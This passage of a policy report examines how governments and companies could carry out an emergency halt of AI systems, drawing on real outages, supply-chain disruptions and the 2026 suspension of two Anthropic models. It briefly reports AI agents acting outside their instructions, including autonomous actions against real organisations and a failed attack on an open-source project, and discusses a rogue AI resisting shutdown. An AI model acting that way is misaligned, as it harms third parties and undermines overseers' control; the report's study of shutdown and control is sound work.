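At 4:58 am on 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers began to lose its mobile, home telephone and internet services. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted 26 hours. Canada's telecommunications regulator published the summary of an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review found that staff tidying up router settings had deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the network. The core routers crashed within minutes.

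The change was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had first rated high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory.

Rogers managed its routers over a network that ran through the same core. When the core failed, remote staff could not reach the broken routers, and the operations centre had no link from another company. Staff also used Rogers phones, so the company had to send competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites to let people there talk to each other. Without the routers' error logs, staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half the length of the outage.

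Xona Partners advise operators to separate the management network from the one that carries customers' traffic, both physically and in software. They also recommend links from other companies for important sites and a second means of communication for critical staff. Rogers has since done all of this. The duty manager in the invented case could get much of the same protection from a second SIM card on another network, if she has it before the emergency. It would help less in a blackout like the Iberian one, when all the mobile networks were losing power.

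### When nobody can log in

The AWS outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a database in northern Virginia that many of the company's other services rely on. Two copies of a program that updates the database's internet address were running at the same time. The slower copy overwrote new settings with old ones, and the faster one then deleted the old settings as obsolete. That left the address blank, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

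Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other failures continued into the afternoon. The system that manages AWS's servers had so much work waiting that it stopped making progress, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering it.

For the first hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in, including some trying to manage machines in other regions. The online support centre switched to another region as planned, but faulty account data made it block legitimate users for almost three hours. Customers could therefore lose access to their controls and the usual way of asking for help at the same time. The outage also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. A crisis team with Signal as its backup could have lost it along with the cloud service it was trying to control.

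Companies often keep the password to an emergency account in a safe so that someone can still get in when normal logins fail. During this outage, some customers got errors even with their root credentials, the most powerful login an AWS account has. An emergency account is of little use if it relies on the same sign-in service as ordinary accounts.

Servers that were already running kept running. AWS's management system holds a temporary lease on each physical server, and once a lease had lapsed, changes to the state of customers' machines on that server, including stopping them, had to wait for a new one. AWS does not say how many customers tried and failed to stop a machine, but the design suggests that a cloud failure can leave an AI running while weakening the controls for switching it off.

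AWS disabled the address-updating program worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to test the recovery of its server-management system and to limit how much capacity an automatic safeguard can remove at once. These changes make a repeat less likely, but a company planning for a halt also needs a way to stop its machines without using the cloud provider's login page.

### When the engineers have to go in person

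Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command meant to measure spare capacity had disconnected all its data centres from each other. A bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its sites, automatically withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, so they became unreachable too. The outage lasted more than six hours according to Bisnow, and more than seven according to ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis*.

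Unlike Rogers, Facebook had an *out-of-band* network, a second route for managing equipment when the main one fails. But that network was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. Losing DNS also broke many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages. Employees could not use their email or internal messaging, and their badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

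Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that they could not get in. Facebook says only that they were delayed, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even on site. Either way, security measures designed to stop intruders slowed the repair.

Facebook considers this a good trade, since it needs protection every day and an outage like this should be rare. The trade is harder to accept at an AI data centre, where the locks that keep out someone trying to steal a model also delay an engineer sent to shut it down. A guard with a mechanical key in a sealed box would reduce the delay without leaving the building open. Posting a qualified engineer there at night would also save the hour's drive.

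Facebook had run drills for years that took whole regions offline, and it credits them for a smooth restart. It had never simulated losing the network between its data centres.

### Links that fail separately

No single backup would have covered every failure in these outages, so a shutdown path needs several backups that have little in common. The table lists the main candidates.

| Means | What it offers | Main limits |
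|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | Staff can control equipment while the main network is down | It may share cables, power, DNS or logins with the main network |
| Priority calling | An official's call goes ahead of others on a crowded network | The network and the recipient's phone must both work |
| Satellite phone or terminal | The link avoids local masts and exchanges | It needs power and a clear view of the sky, and relies on the satellite company's ground stations and software |
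| High-frequency radio | Messages travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres with no network in between | It needs trained operators and large antennas, carries little data, and varies with the time of day and solar activity |
| Staff on site | Somebody can act even if every remote control fails | They still need an authentic order, and every shift costs money |

In the United States, officials and essential workers can enrol in the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service and enter a code from a card to give their calls priority. The service is designed for congestion, so it would not have helped a call reach a Rogers phone during the July 2022 outage. Xona Partners suggest low-orbit satellites as a backup link for remote sites, which would keep working if an operator's core network failed.

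High-frequency radio bounces signals off the upper atmosphere. It has low capacity, but an order to stop one site needs only a few words and an authentication code from a printed sheet. However, anyone with a suitable receiver can listen, including people working with the suspect system. A strong solar flare can also block the signal on the daylight side of the Earth.

A company could avoid having to deliver the order by telling staff to cut the power whenever they lose contact with headquarters for, say, two hours. But such a rule would have turned the networking mistake behind Facebook's outage into the closure of every data centre.

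### What officials discussed in RAND's exercise

The RAND exercise with a simulated group of presidential advisers is the closest thing to a national-level rehearsal of such an order. In the second round of all four runs, participants recommended measures that needed large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. But Smith and colleagues report that someone pointed out in only one run that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable.

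Players never had to deliver an order, so the exercise provides no evidence about how well officials would act without their usual communication links. It does suggest that experienced people can plan a response without asking how their instructions will reach the people who must carry them out.

Participants also wanted different responses depending on who was behind the attack. They could not, for example, treat China as the attacker while seeking its help against a rogue AI. But they identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Officials could draft and rehearse an order to isolate them in advance, since they would not have to wait for investigators to identify the attacker.

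An order may also have to cross a border. Participants noted that foreign companies make many of the robots and other connected machines that a government might want to stop, so the shutdown path would include those companies' staff.

### Emergency calls and public alerts

The public still needs to call for help while the manager is trying to reach her third site. In 2025 and 2026, some emergency call centres were using AI to transcribe and translate calls and to answer their non-emergency lines. The telephone network can deliver an emergency call without these tools. If the AI stops, call takers type their own notes, wait for a human interpreter and answer the routine calls themselves.

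The extra work could still be serious. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre receives 1,000 calls a day and an AI system fully handles 400 routine ones. Without the system, staff would have to handle 1,000 calls instead of 600, an increase of two-thirds, and people would probably call more than usual that day. No public count seems to show how many centres have cut staff because of AI. A centre could reduce the load with a recorded message asking routine callers to try again later.

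Public alerts depend less on AI. An official writes a message, conventional software checks the sender's credentials and the format, and mobile networks broadcast the message to phones in the affected area. AI can help draft or translate the text, or spot wildfires in camera footage. Without AI, officials can use prepared translations, though they may learn of some fires later.

Both services are more exposed to the loss of the systems that carry or host them. During the AWS outage, people calling businesses that used Amazon Connect, the AWS call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. An emergency centre that rented a similar service would face the same risk if a halt closed the data centre behind it. The Rogers outage also stopped 9-1-1 calls. Rogers' masts were still on, and a phone that detects its own network may not look for another. Xona Partners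 therefore want operators to test whether emergency roaming, which would let customers call through a competitor, works when a network has failed but its masts are still on.

An alert about a halt also needs to include instructions for the public. Participants in two of RAND's runs wanted prepared public messages but could not agree on the content. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

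### Four ways to stop the computing

Once the order arrives, staff can end inference, revoke credentials, isolate the network or cut the power.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue | Whether it needs software |
|---|---|---|---|
| End inference | The model's answers, and so the decisions of agents that use it | Programs the agents started, and copies of the model elsewhere | Yes |
| Revoke credentials | New access to other systems | The model, and sessions that are already open | Yes |
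| Isolate the network | Contact with the outside | Computing inside the isolated area | Yes if staff change router settings, no if they unplug cables |
| Cut the power | Everything on the circuit | Equipment on other circuits or at other sites | Yes through building-management software, no by hand or with a hard-wired switch |

The methods that need software are faster and more selective, so it makes sense to try them first. However, they depend on login and management systems like those that failed in the three outages.

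Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends combining several methods. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious case was a failed attack on an open-source software project.

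Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Staff should be able to break the agent's link to its model and quickly restrict its network access. The NCSC also advises separating the machines that run the agent, the supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible. Staff can then cut the agent off from its model at the inference service, even if the agent has taken control of its own machine.

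The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity. If an agent has been using the duty manager's account, revoking its access locks her out too. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which matters because many systems accept a credential until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. However, expiry can cut off useful systems as well as dangerous ones. In the AWS outage, some database machines could not renew their credentials, and automated software tried to replace the machines, failed, and left customers unable to use their databases.

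At the top of the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions, an agent has no external network access and uses a model on local hardware. Such an agent has few ways to harm anyone outside, but nobody can stop it remotely, so somebody has to be near the machine. The NCSC suggests organisations start by running their experiments in office hours, when more people are watching.

This guidance is for organisations that run agents, so it does not cover how a government would deliver an order to a whole provider. It is advice rather than law, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

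### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have an *emergency power-off* button, usually near an exit, for use in a fire or when somebody is getting an electric shock. In a hard-wired system, pressing the button sends a current through a coil, which releases a spring in the breaker and opens the circuit. This uses no software, network or trained model. A well-designed system also disconnects the battery units' output, so the computers don't keep running on backup power as they do when a utility cuts its line.

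The button needs a person beside it, intact wiring and, in the common design, a small power supply for the coil. It may cover only one room, so a large site could have many. Some sites have no button because their owners fear somebody will press it by accident. At others, the button may only signal building-management software, in which case it is no more independent than that software. Staff can check this by tracing the wiring and testing the breakers during planned maintenance.

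Some of the RAND participants similarly concluded that robots and industrial controls would need shutdown switches physically built into them, because a compromised machine might ignore a remote command. Participants in two runs also worried about security and civil rights if many networked products had such switches. A switch that works only by hand would ease the worry about hackers, but somebody would have to visit every machine.

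A sudden loss of power can corrupt data and destroy evidence of what the model was doing. The site's telephone equipment needs its own power supply so that the engineer can still report afterwards. At a very large site, she should call the grid operator before cutting the power, because demand will drop suddenly.

### Confirming that the machines have stopped

When a site stops responding, the manager cannot tell from her screen whether its computers are off or only its link has failed. In Facebook's 2021 outage, for example, the company's DNS servers were unreachable but still working. She should treat the site as running until somebody has checked it.

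Power readings help confirm a shutdown, but a partial fall is weak evidence. When Facebook's data centres lost contact with each other, individual sites reported drops of tens of megawatts because their computers had less to do, although nobody had switched them off. A reading near zero on every supply to the AI equipment, including the batteries and generators, is much better evidence, especially if the engineer has also seen that the breakers are open.

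Other systems may still be processing an agent's earlier instructions, so Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions before restarting anything. It also recommends that the organisation decide in advance who may approve a restart. The manager should authenticate that approval as carefully as the original order.

Until the engineer calls from the third site, the manager can accurately tell the official only that two sites have stopped and that she does not know whether the third has.

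## Fuel, food and medicine supply during a halt

A halt can last only as long as people can still get fuel, food and medicine. Trained models help companies decide how much of these to order, but most of the software used to move goods follows fixed rules. Companies that lost this software to cyberattacks mostly kept goods moving by hand, though with more waste and some empty shelves. But most of them had competitors that were still working normally, which might not be the case in a wide halt.

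### What the software does

A supermarket chain has to decide today how much milk should arrive on Thursday. A program forecasts each shop's sales, subtracts the milk already in stock or on its way, and orders the difference plus a reserve. Warehouse software issues loading instructions to workers or machines, and routing software plans the deliveries. Imported goods also have to clear customs, and everything has to be paid for.

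| Task | Fixed rules or equations | Where companies use trained models | Likely effect of losing the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts | Averages of past sales, adjusted for the season | Forecasts that take account of weather, prices and promotions | Larger errors |
| Replenishment orders | Order more when stock falls below a set level | The forecast behind that level | Orders based on old or cruder figures |
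| Warehouse control | Stock records, conveyors and picking lists | Robots that recognise items by camera | People pick those items |
| Routing | Programs that search for short routes | Predictions of travel time | Longer routes and more late deliveries |
| Customs | Tariff tables and document checks | Scores that pick out suspicious shipments | Officers choose inspections by rule or at random |
| Payment | Checks on the PIN, balance and limit | Fraud detection | Banks accept more fraud or refuse more payments |

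Large retailers use trained models more than small retailers do, and small retailers may still forecast with a spreadsheet. An order limited to frontier models would leave both kinds of forecast running. It might stop a model that answers suppliers' emails or fills in customs forms, but office staff can do that work, though more slowly.

How a shop's ordering program handles a missing forecast may matter more than the forecast's accuracy. If the program treats a missing forecast as zero demand, it orders nothing, and the shop runs short of milk by the weekend. An engineer can prevent this by having the program repeat last week's order when no forecast arrives.

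### How worse forecasts empty shelves

Companies hold *safety stock* for the days when customers buy more than the forecast predicted. The usual formula is:

safety stock = *z* × σ × √*L*

σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, which measures the error's typical size. *L* is the lead time, the number of days between an order and its delivery. The company chooses a higher *z* the less often it wants to run out. If the errors follow a bell curve, a *z* of 1.65 means stock lasts until the next delivery about 95 percent of the time. The formula uses the square root of the lead time because errors on different days partly cancel out.

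Suppose a pharmacy's daily forecast errors for a painkiller have a standard deviation (σ) of 20 units, and deliveries take four days. For about a 95 percent chance of avoiding a stockout, the pharmacy needs a safety stock of 1.65 × 20 × √4, or 66 units. If it loses its forecasting model and σ rises to 30, 66 units give a *z* of only 1.1, and the chance of avoiding a stockout falls to about 86 percent. A shop with 10,000 such products would run out of roughly 1,400 before the next delivery instead of 500.

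Late trucks would do more harm than bad forecasts alone. If the lead time also rose from four days to nine, the same 66 units would be enough only about 77 percent of the time, and the pharmacy would need 149 units to get back to 95 percent.

A 50 percent rise in the forecast error is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary week. In the M5 competition, where teams forecast sales at Walmart stores, the winning machine-learning entry had an error about 22 percent lower than the best conventional benchmark. Going back to the benchmark would raise the error by nearly 30 percent, and the pharmacy would avoid a stockout about 90 percent of the time. During a halt, however, customers who expect shortages would buy more than usual, and neither method predicts this extra buying well.

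The pharmacy can protect itself against the larger error by raising its stock from 66 to 99 units. If every pharmacy does this in the same week, each orders 33 extra units from wholesalers, although patients are taking no more painkillers than before. The wholesalers may mistake the extra orders for real demand and order even more from the manufacturers. Supply managers call this amplification the *bullwhip effect*. Wholesalers could limit it by capping each customer's orders at last month's level.

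### Running a supply chain by hand

The closest thing to a test of losing forecasts happened at Marks & Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer. After a cyberattack in April 2025, it disconnected its warehouse management systems, and staff did the forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. According to the company's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), the shops stayed open throughout, and food sales for the half-year rose by 7.8 percent.

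Staff allocating food by hand sent shops more than they could sell at full price, and the resulting waste largely explains why the operating margin on food fell from 5.1 to 2.0 percent. On food sales of about £4.5 billion over six months, that drop amounts to roughly £140 million. A government could reasonably accept such a cost in an emergency, since customers still got their food.

Clothing and household goods did worse because so many of them sell online. Customers could not order from the website for more than six weeks (Fortune, 2025) or collect orders from shops until August. Online sales of these goods fell by 42.9 percent over the half-year. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) put incident costs at £131.3 million, excluding lost profit, and the insurance payment at £100 million. The company says it uses AI selectively, for example in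 pricing and waste reduction. It is unclear whether the forecasting system it lost contained a trained model.

Manual work was less successful at United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main wholesaler for the American chain Whole Foods. UNFI found intruders on 5 June 2025 and, according to CyberScoop, shut down its whole network. *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network's vulnerability* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) describes bare shelves across the country within days. Pharmacies at Cub, a supermarket chain UNFI owns, were back online by 11 June, but with delays. On 26 June, three weeks after finding the intruders, UNFI (2025) reported in a filing that it had restored its ordering and invoicing systems.

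Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports UNFI's estimate that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales and incurred $65 million to $75 million in costs. About $20 million of the costs came from extra labour, spoilage and the inefficiency of working by hand. UNFI had lost the ordinary software that takes orders and sends them to warehouses to be filled, and nothing suggests that the loss of an AI system caused the shortages.

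On 27 June 2017, malware that had spread through Ukrainian accounting software wiped machines throughout the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to rebuild almost all its computers. AI appears to have played no part in the incident. Some port terminals could not match containers to trucks, and staff took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its shipping volume fell by only 20 percent. The company put its loss at $250 million to $300 million.

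Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. Its staff needed an intact copy of the system that controlled logins, and the only one they found was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. A company preparing for a halt can keep such a copy offline.

### When many companies share a supplier

A halt that closed data centres would resemble the ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, which runs supply-chain software for more than 3,000 companies in 76 countries, according to SecurityWeek. On 21 November 2024 Blue Yonder disclosed that the attack had disrupted the computers on which it hosts software for customers. Starbucks tracked its employees' pay with pen and paper, according to Fortune (2024). The supermarket chain Morrisons lost the system that managed its fresh-food warehouses and switched to a manual backup, which affected deliveries.

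Five days after the disclosure, Starbucks could process its payroll again and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's had its service back, but Morrisons was still using its backup, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Blue Yonder would not disclose how many customers the attack had affected, so the total loss is unknown. The company sells machine-learning forecasts, but these customers described failures involving warehouses, work schedules and pay.

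The attack on Change Healthcare is more worrying because it affected medicine across the United States. The company carries claims and insurance checks between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. On 21 February 2024 the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat disabled much of its system. A hospital executive told Congress that some patients could not get their prescriptions filled and others had to pay for them out of pocket, in testimony quoted by Becker's Hospital Review's *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*. The payment failure kept patients from getting medicine even where the pharmacy had it.

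The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals about three weeks after the attack. Of these, 74 percent had seen a direct effect on patient care, and 60 percent needed between two weeks and three months to resume normal operations. Most hospitals tried workarounds, but 81 percent called them only somewhat successful, and two-thirds found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another company, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2024). The survey relies on hospitals' own judgement, and hospitals wanted financial help at the time. Even so, the difficulty of switching is a serious warning, because other companies doing the same work were still running.

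The failure of Change Healthcare, which also didn't involve the loss of AI, suggests that officials should look for companies that process a large share of a country's prescriptions or payments, whether or not they use AI. Closing the data centre that one of them relies on could keep medicine from patients on the first day of a halt. Insurers could reduce the harm by agreeing in advance to pay for emergency supplies that pharmacies hand out without an electronic check.

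### One company's outage and everybody's

These outages were probably more damaging than a narrow halt would be. The companies lost stock records, warehouse controls or invoicing, and some had to treat every computer as infected. A retailer that lost only its frontier model would keep these systems, and its staff could trust them. Even a retailer that lost every trained model could see what was in its warehouse, which UNFI's staff could not easily do.

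A wide halt would probably do more damage than these outages did, because competitors covered for the companies that failed. Shoppers who found no bread at Whole Foods could try a shop with a different wholesaler, and Marks & Spencer customers could buy a shirt elsewhere. The companies could also bring in outside specialists and pay for overtime. If all wholesalers lost their ordering software on the same morning, they would compete for the same specialists, temporary workers and trucks, and customers would have nowhere else to buy.

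Retailers could reduce this uncertainty by running one region on simple forecasts for two weeks and recording the waste and empty shelves. The trial would be more informative if several competitors ran it at the same time, since that would show whether their larger forecasting errors overloaded the wholesalers they share.

### How many days of stock there are

The best official figures are for fuel. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) calculates days of supply by dividing the fuel in storage by recent demand. Its *Weekly Supply Estimates* (2026) puts distillate (diesel and heating oil) at 26.5 days on 13 November 2026. Estimates for food and medicine are much rougher. *When Trucks Stop, America Stops*, by the American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby, estimates how soon supplies would run short if every truck stopped. German law requires pharmacies and wholesalers to hold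 minimum stocks of medicine.

| Supply | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US diesel and heating oil | 26.5 days | National stock divided by recent demand (EIA) |
| US jet fuel | 25.4 days | Same |
| US gasoline | 24.9 days | Same |
| Perishable food in US shops | About 3 days | The truckers' estimate of when significant shortages begin |
| Water-treatment chemicals in the US | 7 to 14 days | The truckers' figure for the usual time between deliveries |
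| Medicines in German pharmacies | At least 7 days | Legal minimum, based on average demand |
| Medicines at German wholesalers | At least 14 days | Legal minimum, based on average demand |

The truckers' figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because truckers have an interest in showing how much the country needs them and people could still drive during an AI halt. The averages also obscure products that can't be stockpiled. Hospitals need constant fresh supplies of technetium-99m, which they use for heart and bone scans, because half of it decays every six hours.

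The EIA's figure of 26.5 days assumes that refineries make no more fuel. In the week it covers, American refineries produced 5.2 million barrels of distillate a day, while the country used 3.8 million and exported about 1.4 million. Refineries mostly run on conventional automation, so production would probably continue through a halt, and if it did not, the government could restrict exports. The country as a whole is therefore unlikely to run out of diesel, though a particular town might if nobody sends a tanker there.

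Other countries have larger reserves on paper. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports, according to the agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. A country that imports half its oil can meet that rule with 45 days' consumption. Much of the oil is crude and still needs refining. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf crude is flowing again, but diesel isn’t* (2026), member governments held about 1.1 billion barrels in October 2026, of which just over 200 million were diesel. The IEA deducts 10 percent when it calculates days of cover because some oil, such as what remains at the bottom of a tank, is unavailable.

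Diesel stocks were unusually low in late 2026 because of the wars in Iran and Ukraine. In September the American East Coast had 32 percent less distillate than its five-year average for the season, and the EIA expected stocks there to stay 20 to 30 percent below average through the winter. The national shortfall had narrowed to 8 percent by 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Refinery Utilization Rose to 97.8% in Week Ended Nov. 27* (2026). But Morningstar's *Global Diesel Squeeze to Drag Into 2027, IEA Says* (2026) reports that the IEA expects supplies to stay tight well into 2027. A halt during that winter would start with less diesel to spare than usual.

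### Which shortages could end the halt

A lack of diesel for backup generators is the shortage most likely to block the halt. Telephone exchanges, grid control centres and water plants would need a lot of diesel only in a blackout, which a halt alone would probably not cause. In a blackout, many of them would need a delivery within about three days, and any data centre still running on its own generators would compete for the same tankers.

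Dispatchers could manage this by hand only if they had enough tankers. Suppose a region has 2,000 generators, each with three days' fuel, so about 667 need refuelling each day. If routing software lets each tanker serve ten sites a day, the region needs 67 tankers. If dispatchers working from maps can fit in only seven, it needs about 95, and it may not have 28 more tankers with drivers. The dispatchers could serve the sites on the shutdown path first and let some others lose power. They could also plan a fixed rota beforehand, so that each driver visits the same sites every three days and nobody has to calculate routes during the emergency.

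Political pressure to reverse the order could start with food in the first week, since shelves were bare within days of UNFI's shutdown. Medicine would probably be the strongest reason to reverse it, because a patient who runs out of insulin may have only days to live. If prescriptions depend on a hosted payment system, this pressure could begin before shoppers notice any food shortages.

Payment problems could also stop diesel deliveries. A fuel depot that can't check a customer's account may refuse to load the tanker, even if its pumps work. A government guarantee to pay the bill later would solve this if the depot had a printed list of the customers covered.

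## Cyber defence when defenders lose their AI

Attacks like those that emptied shelves at UNFI's customers and wiped Maersk's computers could also happen during a halt, when defenders may have lost some of their own AI. For most organisations, relying on that AI would be a costly dependence. It could become a blocking one if intruders got into the telephone links or management networks that carry the shutdown order.

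### Where defenders use AI

Security software on a laptop has to assess unfamiliar files. Older programs compare each file with a list of known malware. Newer ones also use a *malware classifier*, a small model trained on harmful and harmless files, which scores a new file by how closely it resembles each group. The classifier often runs on the laptop itself, so it keeps working without an internet connection.

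*Anomaly detection* examines behaviour instead of files. A model learns what is normal on a network and raises an alert when, for example, a hospital printer starts sending data abroad at night. Analysts decide which alerts matter, which is called *triage*. A small model may discard the obvious false alarms, while a frontier model summarises the rest. Frontier models can also find *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an intruder could use) in a program's code and write patches for them.

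| Task | Typical model | If frontier models stop | If every trained model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging files | Small, on the device | Nothing changes | The program recognises only malware on its list |
| Anomaly detection | Small, on a local server or in the supplier's data centre | Nothing changes | Fixed rules remain, such as an alert after ten failed logins |
| Alert triage | A small filter, sometimes with a frontier model | Analysts lose the summaries | Fixed rules and analysts sort the alerts |
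| Finding vulnerabilities | Increasingly a frontier model | People and conventional scanning programs find fewer flaws | Same |
| Patching | A frontier model may write the patch, and conventional software installs it | Programmers write the patch | Same |

An order that closed data centres would stop the anomaly detectors hosted in them and prevent suppliers from updating the malware classifiers on people's devices. These classifiers would still be useful for a while, but would get worse as new malware appeared. Anomaly detectors that kept running would probably raise more false alarms, because staff in an emergency log in at odd hours and use unfamiliar backup systems.

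### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The nearest real case is the US government's order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. It gave the public access to Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but limited Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

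The order, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. That evening the company cut off every user of the two models but left its other models running. Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Simon Willison's script kept getting answers for about three times that long after the order arrived, so either the 90 minutes started later or the company missed the deadline.

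Some defenders kept an older version, Mythos Preview. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, the security company Dragos and the network supplier Cisco confirmed that they still had it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access. Anthropic did not explain how it had decided who could keep access.

Approved defenders were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the model could return to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Engadget's *Anthropic gets US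 government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that the list included more than 100 institutions, among them major corporations and government agencies.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The defenders had waited two weeks for permission that put them only a few days ahead of everyone else. Officials could have drawn up the list of approved defenders before the emergency and attached it to the original order.

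### What the defenders lost

Security specialists objected within days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and that no real risk justified it.

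In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, describes what defenders lost. Companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, test their defensive procedures and learn what frontier models could do in security work. She feared that the suspension would shorten the time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. She also warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push staff towards workarounds that are harder to see.

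These accounts describe lost preparation, and none describes an alarm that went unanswered because Mythos was off. No published report seems to trace a breach, an outage or a missed patch to the suspension. That is mildly reassuring, but Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, and other models were still running. Victims may also take months to discover a breach, and many never announce it.

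Losing Fable 5 probably did little harm to defenders. Some security professionals had complained that its safeguards blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The version that returned in July was even stricter, because Anthropic had added a classifier that also flags more harmless coding requests.

A later suspension could do more damage. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Visa, published a letter about the coming wave of AI-driven attacks. They wanted AI developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Several signatories sell these models, but the advice may still be right.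 Hospitals that follow it and build their defences around a hosted frontier model will have much more to lose in a suspension than the Glasswing partners did.

### What attackers would keep

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A hospital loses a hosted model when the provider switches it off, but a criminal who has downloaded an *open-weight* model can keep using it whatever the government orders. Anyone can copy and run such a model's trained parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

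The size of this advantage depends on how good the downloadable models are. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

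AISI cautions that it tested only two open-weight models for this estimate. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and those networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

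The headline range also understates the lag of the other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore more than seven months.

AISI and CAISI then tested a newer model, Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reports that on the same simulated network K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These preliminary results suggest that attackers can already download a model able to break into a small, badly defended network once somebody has given it a way in, although the best closed models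 were still well ahead.

How much a halt disadvantages defenders depends on its scope. If it stops only one company's models, defenders can switch to another company's, which will probably be better than anything attackers can download. If it stops every frontier model, defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, if they have suitable chips and staff who know how to run them. A small hospital may have neither. An order to stop every trained model would be the worst for defenders, because criminals would keep using their models after hospitals had complied.

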